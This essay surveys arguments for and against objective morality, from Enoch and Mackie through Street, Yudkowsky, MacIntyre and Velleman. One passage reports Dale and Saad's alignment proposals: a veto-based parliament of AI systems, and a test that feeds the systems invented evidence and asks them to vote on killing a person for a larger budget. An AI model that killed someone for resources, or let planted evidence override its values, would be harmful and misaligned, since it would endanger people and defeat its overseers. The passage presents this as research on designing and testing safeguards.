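In the abstract of *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, Enoch defends the step by comparing it with arguments about mathematics. We can't see numbers, but some philosophers think we should believe in them because science can't do without them. Physicists believe in electrons because they need them to explain their experiments. Enoch thinks we are entitled to rely on our best explanations because we are essentially creatures who explain things, and he thinks we are essentially creatures who deliberate too. He concludes that anyone who believes in electrons because explanation requires them should also believe in whatever deliberation requires.

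Worsnip rejects the analogy in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. Sepielli suggests one way it might fail. The world may be orderly enough for good explanations to be a guide to the truth, but Enoch gives no reason to think it also contains the truths that deliberation seems to call for. Sepielli also has doubts about step 1. A stick in water looks bent, but someone who believes this is an illusion isn't committed to thinking the stick is bent. Someone who has accepted an argument against objective reasons could likewise treat the feeling that there is a right answer as an illusion.

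In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to make the argument less dependent on practical needs. Kelley argues that people are justified in believing in objective facts about reasons because they need that belief to inquire successfully. This is an improvement because successful inquiry is more closely connected with truth than the castaway's survival is.

But even if one of these arguments works, it doesn't show which things people have reason to do. For example, when Caligula deliberates between two ways of torturing somebody, he may need to believe that one is the better choice, but he doesn't need to believe that he should stop.

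### Would moral facts be too strange to exist?

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Anyone who recognised one would see that she had to pursue it, whatever she wanted. People would also need a special faculty to detect such values. Mackie called this the argument from queerness, and found it easier to believe that all our moral claims are false than that such values exist.

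Realists often reply that numbers are strange too. They have no location and nobody can see them, but we know that seven is prime. The comparison only partly helps, because the fact that seven is prime doesn't require anybody to do anything. Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Epistemology*, thinks that in morality we aim at answers that don't depend on who is judging. But he says that mathematics, science and history aren't a model for moral knowledge, because people who want to live together have to align their motives as well as their beliefs.

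Reasons for belief are a better comparison, since Boghossian argued that everyone has to accept some absolute facts about them. Someone who has examined the fossils has a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, even if she would prefer that they hadn't. If reasons like hers were too strange to exist, Mackie's argument couldn't give anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

This is a good answer to the charge that such reasons are impossible, but it provides no evidence that moral reasons exist. Fossils support a belief about dinosaurs by making it more likely to be true. It is much less clear what would support an action. Some realists avoid the difficulty by identifying goodness with something we can detect with faculties we already have, and pleasure is the obvious candidate.

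### Do we know directly that pleasure is good and pain is bad?

Someone who touches a hot stove doesn't seem to need a moral theory to learn that pain is bad. Neil Sinhababu has developed this thought into an argument that pleasure is the only good thing. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues roughly as follows:

1. We should trust a way of forming beliefs to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true. If 954 out of 1,000 are true, we should give the next one a probability of 95.4%.
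2. Introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like, is reliable. For example, it tells us that our experiences of sound have volume.
3. When we attend to pleasure, we find that it is good, and when we attend to displeasure, we find that it is bad.
4. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable on its own. People have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so the methods they used must often have led them astray.
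5. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

This would clearly favor some frames over others. Of the three people who scored one another's frames earlier, the one who holds Welfare would be right, and freedom and ancestral custom would matter only if they affected how people felt.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. We know by introspection that pleasure feels good, but the argument requires us to know by introspection that pleasure is good in a sense that matters to everyone. Sinhababu says that if my experiences of sound have volume, I should expect yours to have it too, and that the same holds for the goodness of pleasure. But a sadist can accept that pleasure would feel good to his victims, just as it does to him, and still see nothing good about their having it.

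The holder of Liberty could also object to the use of introspection. Introspection produces beliefs only about experiences, and being free isn't an experience, so introspection couldn't reveal that freedom is good even if freedom were good. Sinhababu can answer that whatever method the holder of Liberty uses has a poor record. That should worry her, but it doesn't make introspection neutral between Liberty and Welfare.

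Many people would accept the more modest conclusion that there is something wrong with any frame that ignores agony. Agony seems worth stopping to the person who feels it, and it is hard to see why it should matter less because someone else feels it. But frames that condemn needless agony still disagree about a great deal else.

Sinhababu's second argument is about all possible beings with moral feelings, including fictional ones such as Tolkien's hobbits. He thinks that calling something good means saying it should please all of them, and that a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate. A quotation is accurate when its words match the original's. If pleasure also represents things by matching them, then everyone's pleasure accurately represents only other pleasure. He concludes that pleasure is goodness.

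If this argument succeeded, it would privilege one frame for hobbits and for any Martians who can feel moral pleasure and displeasure, but not for an optimiser without feelings. However, many feelings don't seem to represent things by resembling them. Fear of a snake is accurate if the snake is dangerous, whether or not the snake is afraid. Sinhababu prefers resemblance because other accounts would make different things good for different beings, and he holds that moral truth must be universal, which a relativist has no reason to grant. And a sadist who learned that his delight was inaccurate might not be troubled, because he might not care whether his feelings are accurate.

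### Did evolution choose our values?

Even if there are moral facts, people might have no way of knowing them. Sharon Street set out this problem in 2006 as a Darwinian dilemma. Most people think it is good to survive, to look after their children and to return favours, and creatures with these attitudes tended to leave more descendants. Charles Darwin wrote that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

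Street asks how natural selection is related to the moral facts. If it is unrelated to them, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had given us the right values. The idea that our ancestors survived better because they could detect moral facts is poor biology, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who loved their children raised more of them, whether or not loving them was good.

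Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the worry with an example based on one by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain how people can know moral truths. He replies to Street that survival is good and that evolution gave people values that promote it, so those values tend to be right even though the moral facts didn't cause them. Philosophers call this a third-factor account because a third factor, survival, connects our values with the moral facts.

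Sepielli asks what entitles Enoch to start from the claim that survival is good, since Street's challenge casts doubt on all such claims. Enoch could reply that we have to start somewhere, just as biologists explain why our eyes are reliable using what they have learned with their eyes. But Darwin's bee-like people could give a third-factor account too. They could say that the good of the hive is what matters, that evolution made them value it, and that they are therefore right to kill their brothers. A third-factor account may reassure someone who already trusts her own frame, but it doesn't help her compare that frame with theirs.

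Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not the case for impartial benevolence. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but it less easily explains why anyone would think that the good of a stranger on the other side of the world matters as much as her own.

If this is right, it would favour Welfare over Custom without assuming that survival is good. But a belief isn't true just because evolution can't explain it. People might have arrived at impartial benevolence by extending their evolved sympathy for relatives to everyone else. Impartial benevolence also means only promoting everyone's good equally, so we still need to know what that good is. If it is pleasure and the absence of pain, evolution can easily explain why we think so, because animals that didn't mind injuries were more likely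 to die from them.

Dale and Saad consider what these arguments imply for choosing the values of AI systems. If evolution had made all human values hopelessly wrong, we couldn't solve the problem by telling a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because our judgement that it should do so would be just as suspect. Constructivism doesn't fully solve the problem either. On a simple constructivist theory, someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong is mistaken if she would give up this view after reflecting with full knowledge of how it evolved.

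They recommend that powerful AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a wrong change could be catastrophic, whereas people can correct a system that has been too slow to change. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that could act only with a high level of agreement. In one proposed test, researchers would give three systems invented evidence that people evolved to believe premature death is bad for reasons unconnected with moral facts. The systems would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent it. This caution is sensible if the designers' present values are decent, but it would also protect the values of a designer like Caligula.

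### A planet where "right" means something else

Some realists think moral words refer to things roughly the way "water" does. People used the word for the liquid in rivers long before anyone knew that liquid was H₂O, but the word referred to H₂O all along. If people on another planet used "water" for a different clear liquid and said that water isn't H₂O, they would be talking about their liquid, so they wouldn't be contradicting us.

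In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked whether "right" could work like "water". Suppose that on Earth people's use of the word "right" follows whatever has the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, it follows a set of duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do and to praise and criticise one another. Now suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one. People on Earth say it would be right, and people on Moral Twin Earth say it wouldn't. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things, and both could be correct. But they seem to disagree, because one group would have him operate and the other would stop him. Horgan and Timmons concluded that "right" doesn't work this way.

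A realist could accept that people on both planets speak the truth. Clarke-Doane describes Timothy Williamson's reply to Street, which is of this kind. Two groups can use words that stand for different properties, and both can state truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. On this view there are still moral facts, but there are two sets of them, and each planet's frame matches its own set.

Eklund argues that this is a general problem. Suppose one ought to operate but ought* not to. We might say that we have reasons to do what we ought to do, but people who use "ought*" can say just as truly that they have reasons* to do what they ought* to do. Each group can know all the truths it is looking for and still be horrified by what the other does.

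Ordinary realism, which Eklund calls mere realism, is compatible with this, because claims about what people ought* to do can be objectively true too. But an ardent realist, who thinks that reality itself favours some actions, must hold that one of the two concepts is privileged. Eklund doubts that the ardent realist can explain what this means. If "privileged" means something like "the one we ought to use", the other concept can be privileged*, meaning the one we ought* to use. If "privileged" describes some ordinary fact about the concept, the realist has to say why that fact matters to someone deciding what to do.

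The ardent realist might instead deny that the two words could refer to different things. Any word that people use exactly as English speakers use "and" means the same as "and". Perhaps any word that people use to settle what to do must likewise refer to the same property, because its role in deliberation determines what it refers to. People on the two planets would then be disagreeing about the same property, and at least one side would be wrong about the surgeon.

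Eklund has two doubts about this proposal. First, he finds it mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could pick out one property rather than another. The rules for "and" determine when a sentence containing it is true, but knowing that people use a word to settle what to do doesn't tell us whether it applies to the surgeon's operation. Second, even if the proposal worked, other people might have no word with quite the same role as "ought". They might, for instance, use one word to settle what to do when alone and another to settle what to do with others. Someone who knew both systems of concepts could still wonder which to use. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, goes further and argues that fixing reference by role does nothing to secure ardent realism, though he thinks an ardent realist can answer Eklund's challenge in another way.

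### Knowing the facts and deciding what to do

Clarke-Doane thinks the problem would remain even if everyone's words referred to the same property. Suppose a traveller knows all the moral facts about both Earth and Moral Twin Earth. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five and that, in the other sense, she ought* not to. She still has to decide whether to do it, and looking up what her own word "ought" refers to won't help her decide.

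He means that her question is which course of action to take, not that she lacks motivation. She may feel strongly drawn to both. Even if ought* didn't exist and there were only one moral property in the universe, she could still ask whether to be guided by it. He quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

A realist might answer that anyone who really knows what she ought to do has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a relation between her knowledge and her decision, there will be a similar relation, settling*, between her knowledge of what she ought* to do and the opposite decision. If it means that she has committed herself to acting, her commitment has settled the question, rather than a fact she discovered.

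This supports a view on which the last step in deliberation is a decision rather than a belief. Camil Golub has tried to combine a view of this general kind, expressivism, with ardent realism. He argues that if two communities' concepts really compete, we can use ordinary moral argument to show that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund replies that Golub still has to explain why ours would be the true ones. Any explanation that would help an ardent realist is also available to non-expressivists, and faces the same objections.

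Clarke-Doane's argument may prove too much, because a similar argument applies to evidence. Someone could know that the evidence supports believing that bread is nourishing, and still ask whether to believe what the evidence supports or what it supports*, where evidence supports* a belief if it makes that belief less likely to be true. Most of us don't conclude that we have no special reason to believe what the evidence supports. But a man who believed what the evidence supported* would keep getting things wrong, and would soon go hungry as a result. People on Moral Twin Earth needn't get anything wrong, and their lives could go as well by their standards as ours do by our own.

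### Do reasons depend on what people already care about?

Bernard Williams argued for a different limit on what moral facts could do. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach a motivation to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. These include her loyalties, projects and ideals as well as her desires.

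She may be mistaken about her reasons. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, but he doesn't.

In another example, from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family want him to become a soldier because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family may still say that there is a reason for him to join the army. Williams argued that if there is such a reason, it must be possible for Owen to join for that reason. Owen would then have to come to care about it, and Williams couldn't see how deliberation could make him care unless it started from something he already cared about. Without such a starting point, he thought, the family would be bluffing if they insisted that Owen had a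 reason to join, though they could still call him ungrateful or disappointing.

Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams's condition doesn't rule out reasons that apply to everyone. If pure practical reason can move people, as Kant believed, every rational person could deliberate her way to the same moral conclusions, which would satisfy the condition. Korsgaard is right, but someone would still have to show that practical reason has this power, and both her attempt and Gewirth's had trouble with the burglar and the torturer.

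Other realists reject the condition. They say a person can have a reason he can't appreciate, just as someone who can't follow a proof still has a reason to accept its conclusion. On their view, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, and his indifference is a defect. But he might follow every argument and still not care, so his defect can't simply be stupidity.

If Williams was right, a frame could be correct without having authority over everyone. "Torture is wrong" might be true whatever anyone thinks, but a Caligula who cared about nothing that counted against torture would have no reason to refrain from it, just as Harman's Martians have no reason to spare us. If Williams was wrong, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people regardless of what he wants. Eklund's question then applies to that reason too, because Caligula might also have a reason* to continue.

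## Can value systems be compared without neutral ground?

People who condemn Caligula may not need a standard that he could accept. They could judge him by their own values, much as judges convict burglars without asking whether they accept the law against burglary. Some philosophers think that all moral judgement consists of judging by one's own values.

### No view from outside morality

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996) that nobody can step outside morality to judge it. He was criticizing philosophers who agree that slavery is wrong but deny that it is objectively wrong. He called them archimedeans, after Archimedes, who is supposed to have said that he could move the Earth if he had somewhere to stand.

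Dworkin asks what an archimedean is denying. Suppose a man says that abortion is wrong, then adds that it is objectively wrong and would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Dworkin reads these additions as further moral claims, although they sound like philosophy. Anyone who denies them is also taking a moral position, that there is no moral objection to abortion in societies that approve of it. Dworkin finds only silly alternatives to this reading, such as the idea, which nobody believes, that special particles he calls "morons" surround wicked acts and affect our brains.

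Dworkin argues that "no culture's morality is better than another's" is itself a moral claim. He thinks people often hold it because they find universal claims imperialistic and disrespectful. If he is right, relativism isn't neutral, and relativists have to defend it against other moral claims.

Dworkin also thinks that no discovery about the world can overturn morality by itself: "If morality is to be destroyed, it must preside over its own destruction." Suppose scientists proved that people always act from self-interest, whether they know it or not. A rich woman who believes that justice requires higher taxes on the rich would have to conclude that she had some hidden selfish motive. Dworkin says she would still have no reason to change her mind, because her arguments for the taxes were never about her own motives. To have such a reason, she would also need a moral premise, such as Kant's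 view that only acts done from unselfish motives have moral worth.

This seems hasty. If the woman learned that self-interest would have led her to her view whether or not the view was correct, she would have some reason to trust it less, as with the pill-induced belief about baobab trees. The principle that we should distrust beliefs from unreliable sources is about evidence, not morality.

Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, also rejects the idea that claims about objectivity are just more moral claims. He points out that we know a lot about centaurs, including that they have a horse's body, but this gives us no reason to think any exist outside stories. Similarly, we know that it is wrong to trip a stranger to embarrass her, but we can still ask whether morality is more than an expression of human concerns. Dworkin could answer that we know what finding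 a centaur would involve, because centaurs would be animals, but that nobody can say what finding wrongness would involve apart from finding good moral arguments.

Even if Dworkin wins this dispute, a Greek and a Callatian can each say that their own funerals are objectively better and offer reasons that the other rejects. Dworkin would advise them to go on arguing. He concedes that we may never explain why people who disagreed with us, such as the ancient Greeks who defended slavery, missed what we see. In that case, he thinks we should be more modest, but we still have all our reasons for thinking slavery wrong.

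### Talking as if there were moral facts

The philosopher Simon Blackburn accepts much of this and says he had been making the central point since 1980. His theory, quasi-realism, starts from the idea that moral judgements express attitudes and move people to act, rather than report facts. He then tries to show that people who are only expressing attitudes can still speak of truth, knowledge and mistakes.

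For example, somebody who says slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is expressing an attitude towards an imagined world. She opposes slavery there too, and she opposes letting people's approval settle the matter. When she says she may be mistaken about something, she admits that she might change her attitude if she were better informed or more sympathetic, and that the change would be an improvement.

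In his reply to Dworkin, Blackburn (1996) complains that Dworkin wants to call the ordinary view of morality "full-blooded" while also holding that "objectively wrong" only repeats "wrong" with more emphasis. Blackburn thinks that if it does, the view isn't full-blooded. He says he isn't denying anything people ordinarily believe. He wants to explain what moral judgement is, which seems reasonable, since we don't have to decide what to condemn before asking why humans condemn things.

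On Gilbert Harman's theory of moral relativism, Jack, who says eating meat is wrong, and Jill, who says it isn't, can both be right, so it's hard to see what they disagree about. To explain their disagreement, Harman proposed a second way of talking in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), which he called quasi-absolutism and marked with capital letters. When Jack says that eating meat is WRONG, he speaks as if his moral framework were the only one, though he doesn't believe it is. He is expressing an attitude that Jill doesn't share, so they disagree in much the way two people do when one wants to go out and the other wants to stay in.

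Under either theory, no one has to treat all frames as equal. Calling the Callatian code just as good as the Greek one expresses equal regard for both, which a Greek needn't have. A Greek can call the Callatian code worse, but a Callatian can say the same about the Greek code, and so can Caligula about ours. The children of the Greek woman and her Callatian husband, who are attached to both codes, would learn from these theories how to express whatever view they reached about the funeral, but not which view to take.

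### Heaps of pebbles

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a different explanation of why people feel that morality doesn't depend on them. *The Meaning of Right* (2008) compares "right" with "sexy". We could treat "sexy" as depending on both the observer and the person she is looking at. If we instead use the word for one particular observer's taste, the answer depends only on whom she is looking at.

He thinks "right" works in the second way. It names one enormous computation that evaluates any situation by whether anybody died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there was justice, and many other things nobody could list in full. The computation includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, and this is where his idea of extrapolated volition comes in. But what people happen to want at the time isn't one of the criteria, so taking the murder pill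 wouldn't make murder right.

Yudkowsky also imagines a creature that automatically sees any group of objects as having one of five qualities, depending on the remainder when their number is divided by five. It sees the same quality in seventeen apples as in two. The quality isn't an ingredient of the apples, but it is true that seventeen leaves a remainder of 2 and false that it leaves 3. In his view, wrongness isn't an ingredient of events either, but moral claims can still be true or false.

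His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but readers can work out that the number of pebbles must be prime. Suppose one of them thinks 1,957 is correct. A human visitor could show her she is wrong by laying the pebbles out in 19 rows of 103. The visitor would know more about correct heaps than the Pebblesorter did, and still not want to make any. A commenter makes the same point by asking whether a reader who sees that 8 is incorrect will now devote his life to sorting pebbles.

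On Yudkowsky's account, the visitor and the Pebblesorters don't disagree, because "right" and "correct" stand for different things. He says the same about his baby-eating aliens.

In the discussion under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Roko objects that this kind of realism behaves just like anti-realism, because naming our own list of good things "true goodness" won't make aliens with a different list change theirs. A commenter turns this into a charge of chauvinism by asking why we should do what humans prefer when the aliens prefer something else. He thinks the correct answer is "because that's what we prefer". He suggests that people find this hard to accept partly because it seems to allow human cultures to run over one another in the same way.

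Yudkowsky rejects that answer. He says we should save children because children should live, be happy and have fun, and this reason doesn't mention humans. Such reasons move humans, but that fact about us isn't one of the reasons. He seems to be right. Somebody who pulled a child out of a river because her species typically does so would be acting for the wrong reason.

But a baby-eating alien can give an answer of the same form. It can say that children should be eaten, in its own sense of "should", and give a reason that doesn't mention baby-eaters. As on Moral Twin Earth, each side speaks truly in its own language. Another participant says that Yudkowsky singled out this computation from all the possible ones because he looked at human brains and liked what he found there.

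A commenter called Allan granted that it may be a plain fact that some act is right according to Morality_8472, but asked why we should choose that morality over Morality_11283. Yudkowsky replied, much as he later did to Roko, that Allan's own "should" must already refer to some morality. That is a good answer to someone who hopes to choose a morality without already relying on one. It also means that Yudkowsky's theory doesn't compare our frame with the aliens', because "right" is just the theory's name for our frame, and the aliens have their own name for theirs.

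We may not care what baby-eaters call things, but humans could differ from each other in the same way. Yudkowsky expects nearly all humans to share one computation because their brains are so alike. If three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each person a third. If one is a psychopath who wants the whole pie, Yudkowsky says a third each is fair, whatever the psychopath thinks.

One commenter imagines Bob, who values satisfying as many preferences as possible, and Sally, who values following rules that everyone could will. If both would keep these values when fully informed and rational, we can't use the theory to show that either computation is better. Another commenter parodies the point about translation by suggesting that perhaps the English and the Spanish don't disagree about morality either, and the dictionary is wrong to translate *ética* as "ethics" because the Spanish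 word is really about honouring one's family. This is absurd, and the commenter argues that the same reasoning is no better when applied to aliens.

### When a rival explains your failure

Dworkin said that we can keep our convictions even if we can't explain why other people missed what we see. Alasdair MacIntyre asked for more. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he denied that there is any neutral standpoint for judging moral traditions, but he thought that one tradition could still defeat another. Simplified, it happens like this:

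1. A tradition runs into a problem that it can't solve by its own standards, however hard its members try.
2. Some of its members learn a rival tradition thoroughly, as an immigrant learns a language by living among the people who speak it.
3. They find that the rival can solve the problem, and that their old standards count the result as a solution.
4. The rival can also explain why their own tradition was bound to fail.

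Adherents of the first tradition then have reason, by standards they already hold, to admit that the rival is superior. Either tradition could lose this test, since the rival may have problems of its own that the first can solve.

The end of duelling in Britain is a fair test of this idea. The code of honour required a gentleman to challenge a man who had seriously insulted him. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, of plotting to spread Catholicism. Wellington challenged him to a duel, fired and missed. Winchilsea fired into the air, and only then gave Wellington a written apology.

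The code worked badly here by its own standards. An honourable man was supposed to tell the truth and withdraw a false accusation, but if Winchilsea had apologised as soon as Wellington challenged him, people might have taken him for a coward. To avoid that, he had to let Wellington shoot at him before he apologised. The code also allowed a liar with good aim to kill his accuser and keep his reputation.

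Opponents of duelling, many of them Christians and lawyers, had a better method. A court or a frank conversation could establish whether an accusation was true, and a man who had made a false one could take it back without risking his life. They could also explain why men of honour hadn't ended duelling themselves. Anyone who refused to fight looked afraid, whatever his real reason, so each man went on fighting even if most of them would have been glad to stop together. In 1844 the British army changed its Articles of War to say that honourable men could properly offer and accept apologies, and duelling in Britain soon died out.

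That looks like a victory on MacIntyre's terms, but a stubborn duellist could dispute it. He might say that duels were meant to show that a gentleman would rather die than let an insult pass, which a court can't show, and were never meant to discover who was telling the truth. Whether his tradition has failed depends on which of its standards matters most, and its critics can't settle this for him without relying on their own view of honour.

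It's also unclear that a rival tradition won. The army told officers that apologising was honourable, without asking them to give up honour, so we could say that the old code repaired itself. Duelling may also have ended for reasons that had little to do with argument, such as ridicule in newspapers. People who live after such a change naturally tell its history as a story of problems and solutions. If the duellists had won, their descendants might tell an equally satisfying story about how men learned to settle insults themselves instead of relying on lawyers.

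The test gives no reason to reject a tradition that has no problems by its own standards. The consistent Caligula has no such problems, and neither do the Pebblesorters once they understand prime numbers.

### Changes of mind and people who have tried both

Charles Taylor thinks we can sometimes tell that a new view is better by looking at how we got to it from the old one. One of his examples, in "Explanation and Practical Reason" (1993), is Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne. He resents her, and he has been assuming, without quite noticing, that people can't love someone they resent. Once he realises that they can, he no longer doubts that he loves her. Joe knows his new view is better because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, so he doesn't need an independent measure of love.

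The same can happen in moral arguments. A man who says that all people deserve respect, but has never thought of his servants as included, might notice that he has left them out and change how he treats them. If noticing this is enough to move him to the new view, and he could return to the old one only by forgetting it, that is a good reason to prefer the new view. He can recognise this reason himself, though he is no longer neutral.

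Taylor's method works less well when people disagree about what counts as confusion, as Carlsmith's altruist and the egoist she would become by reading the novel would. Accepting only changes that anyone would recognise as gains, such as learning a fact or removing a contradiction, would repeat the earlier tests of coherence and reflection, which many different frames survived.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. He used this test to rank the pleasures of thought above those of the body, and said that if a fool disagrees with Socrates, it is because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

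Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both which they prefer. We could ask the same of people who have lived under two moral codes. If each preferred the code they grew up with, we would learn only that people get used to things. It would be stronger evidence for one code if nearly everyone ended up preferring it, whichever code they grew up with.

Something like this happened in colonial America. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1753 that young colonists whom Native Americans had captured and raised often ran back to their captors after being ransomed, while Native children raised by colonists went back to their own people as soon as they had visited their relatives. Franklin had no systematic figures, and he thought the captives were escaping from hard work as much as anything else. Still, he described movement in one direction, toward Native American life,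 which most colonists would not have expected.

The captives preferred a way of living, which isn't quite a judgement about which code is right. Someone who had been both a free labourer and a slaveholder might well prefer owning slaves. We would get a better answer from people who had also been slaves, but then we are choosing judges by whose experience we think matters, and the slaveholder may disagree. Some codes are also impossible to try out, as an atheist who goes to church every week for a year still hasn't lived as a believer.

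Mill's test has another weakness. When people who know both higher and lower pleasures choose the lower, he said that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher, which dies easily without use. That may be true of some people, but defenders of any moral code could say the same about everyone who abandons it.

### What moralities are for

We could judge a morality by whether it serves its purpose, rather than by who would prefer it. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong argues that people developed moralities mainly to help them cooperate, but also to help each person balance conflicting desires. Since people are partly selfish and partly generous, a morality must meet certain requirements to serve these purposes, such as encouraging people to return favours. So Wong thinks that some moralities are false but more than one is true, because a morality can meet these requirements whether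 it gives priority to individual rights or to relationships and duties to the community.

A reader commenting on the online essay *The Moral Copernican Principle* says that the more sophisticated versions of natural law theory treat moral rules like the rules of engineering. Anyone who wants a bridge to stay up has to follow certain rules, but there are several good ways to design one.

Wong's test has some authority for nearly everyone, because nearly everyone needs other people's help. A society doesn't pass the test just by surviving, since a brutal society can last for centuries by forcing people to work together. Wong also requires a morality to be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods. That rules out many defences of slavery and the subjection of women, because they depended on false beliefs about what slaves and women were like.

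A conqueror who lies to nobody is harder to rule out. He tells his captives that they are as intelligent as he is and that they must work for him because he won. Wong can say that this doesn't justify anything to the captives. But the conqueror may reply that cooperation among his own people is all he wants from a morality, and the fact that moralities began as aids to cooperation doesn't show that he should want more. Antinatalists could make a similar reply, since they don't think the purpose of their view is to keep a society running.

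### Making sense to one another

David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, suggests another job that all moralities do. He is a relativist, and he first answers Boghossian's objection that "wrong relative to the Greek code" merely describes a code. Suppose Velleman is walking down Fifth Avenue and asks the way to Washington Square. "Straight ahead" tells him where to go. "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on New Year's Day" states the same fact, but it won't help him unless he knows who he is and what time it is. Velleman thinks moral claims work like this. When one Greek tells another "That's wrong", it means "wrong for us", and it guides them in a way that an anthropologist's report about Greeks can't.

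This improves on saying that moral claims are about codes, but Velleman still has to explain why a community's customs give its members reasons. He says that people need to live with others, and can do so only if they can make sense of one another. We have to be able to tell whether a friend is angry without asking every time, so it helps if everyone in the neighbourhood takes offence at roughly the same things. People can be eccentric only within limits. In Velleman's example, someone who laughs at manhole covers doesn't have even an unusual sense of humour, because nobody can see it as a sense of humour.

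It follows, surprisingly for a relativist, that some ways of life are more advanced than others. The more advanced ones are better at helping people understand themselves and one another. Every community has this aim, so the standard doesn't belong to any one of them. Velleman adds that this isn't a moral ranking. A more advanced way of life also doesn't give reasons to outsiders. He says Westerners can't tell a Kikuyu mother she has reason not to have her daughter circumcised unless they can find that reason within Kikuyu life, though he is hopeful that it is there.

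A society of masters and slaves could do well by this standard, since everybody in it might know exactly what to expect from everyone else. Velleman answers that shared customs tend to benefit all sides, because people have to coordinate to create them. He borrows David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, each with one oar. If one of them slacks off, the boat goes round in circles, so they both do their share.

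Velleman points out that a tandem bicycle is different, because the lazy rider can let the other do the pedalling. Much of social life seems more like the tandem. A slave may understand his master perfectly and still do all the work. Velleman might say that people whose lives frustrate their most basic needs will find those lives hard to make sense of, and this may be true. But he also says that philosophers can't look at two societies and tell which is better at helping people understand one another. If so, his standard might rank ways of life without anybody being able to use the ranking.

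Velleman's account is more useful for understanding dissidents. A woman who says that her neighbours all admire the wrong people has to give reasons, and Velleman thinks those reasons will fail unless they appeal to something her neighbours already care about. Reformers often argue this way. In 1787, British campaigners against the slave trade adopted a picture of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" They were addressing Christians who already believed that all men were brothers. Velleman's account has more trouble with a dissident who can find no shared value to appeal to. On his view, she has no justification to offer, even if later generations agree with her.

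### Better for every human

*The Moral Copernican Principle* returns to the comparison with physics by describing two people arguing about whether to go to Mars. One says that Earth is objectively the best place to be. The other says that according to relativity no place is special, and that from Mars we are the ones who are far away. The first person overlooks that there may be aliens who would prefer Mars, and planets that would suit us better than Earth. The second overlooks that every human needs oxygen, so Earth is more hospitable than Mars for all humans, whatever their culture.

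The author thinks moral codes are similar. Human brains evolved for particular conditions, so one code can be better than another for every human who has to live by it, though not for every possible mind. When villagers burn a woman as a witch because their crops have failed, outsiders can tell them that this is a bad idea, because burning her won't bring back the crops and people elsewhere have already tried it.

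This is a more modest kind of privilege than moral realists want, but it gives people a reason to change their code. The villagers want food, and they can see that their way of getting it doesn't work without accepting anyone else's values. This kind of privilege also explains how someone can agree that no frame is special from the point of view of the universe and still condemn witch-burning.

It is hard to show that one value system is better for everyone, because a moral code often helps some people at the expense of others. In the 1640s English towns paid Matthew Hopkins to find witches, and he would have lost that income if they had stopped believing in witches. A slaveholder may lose most of what he owns when slavery ends. Some of these men might have been happier in a better society, but that is a guess. If we don't rely on it, we have to say that their losses matter less than other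 people's gains, and a slaveholder who thinks only his own family counts won't accept that.

The comparison works best for practices that harm nearly everyone and are based on mistakes, and less well where people's interests conflict. A code that suited all humans would still not motivate the Pebblesorters, but that need not concern us unless their aims conflicted with ours, for example if they wanted the stones in our houses.
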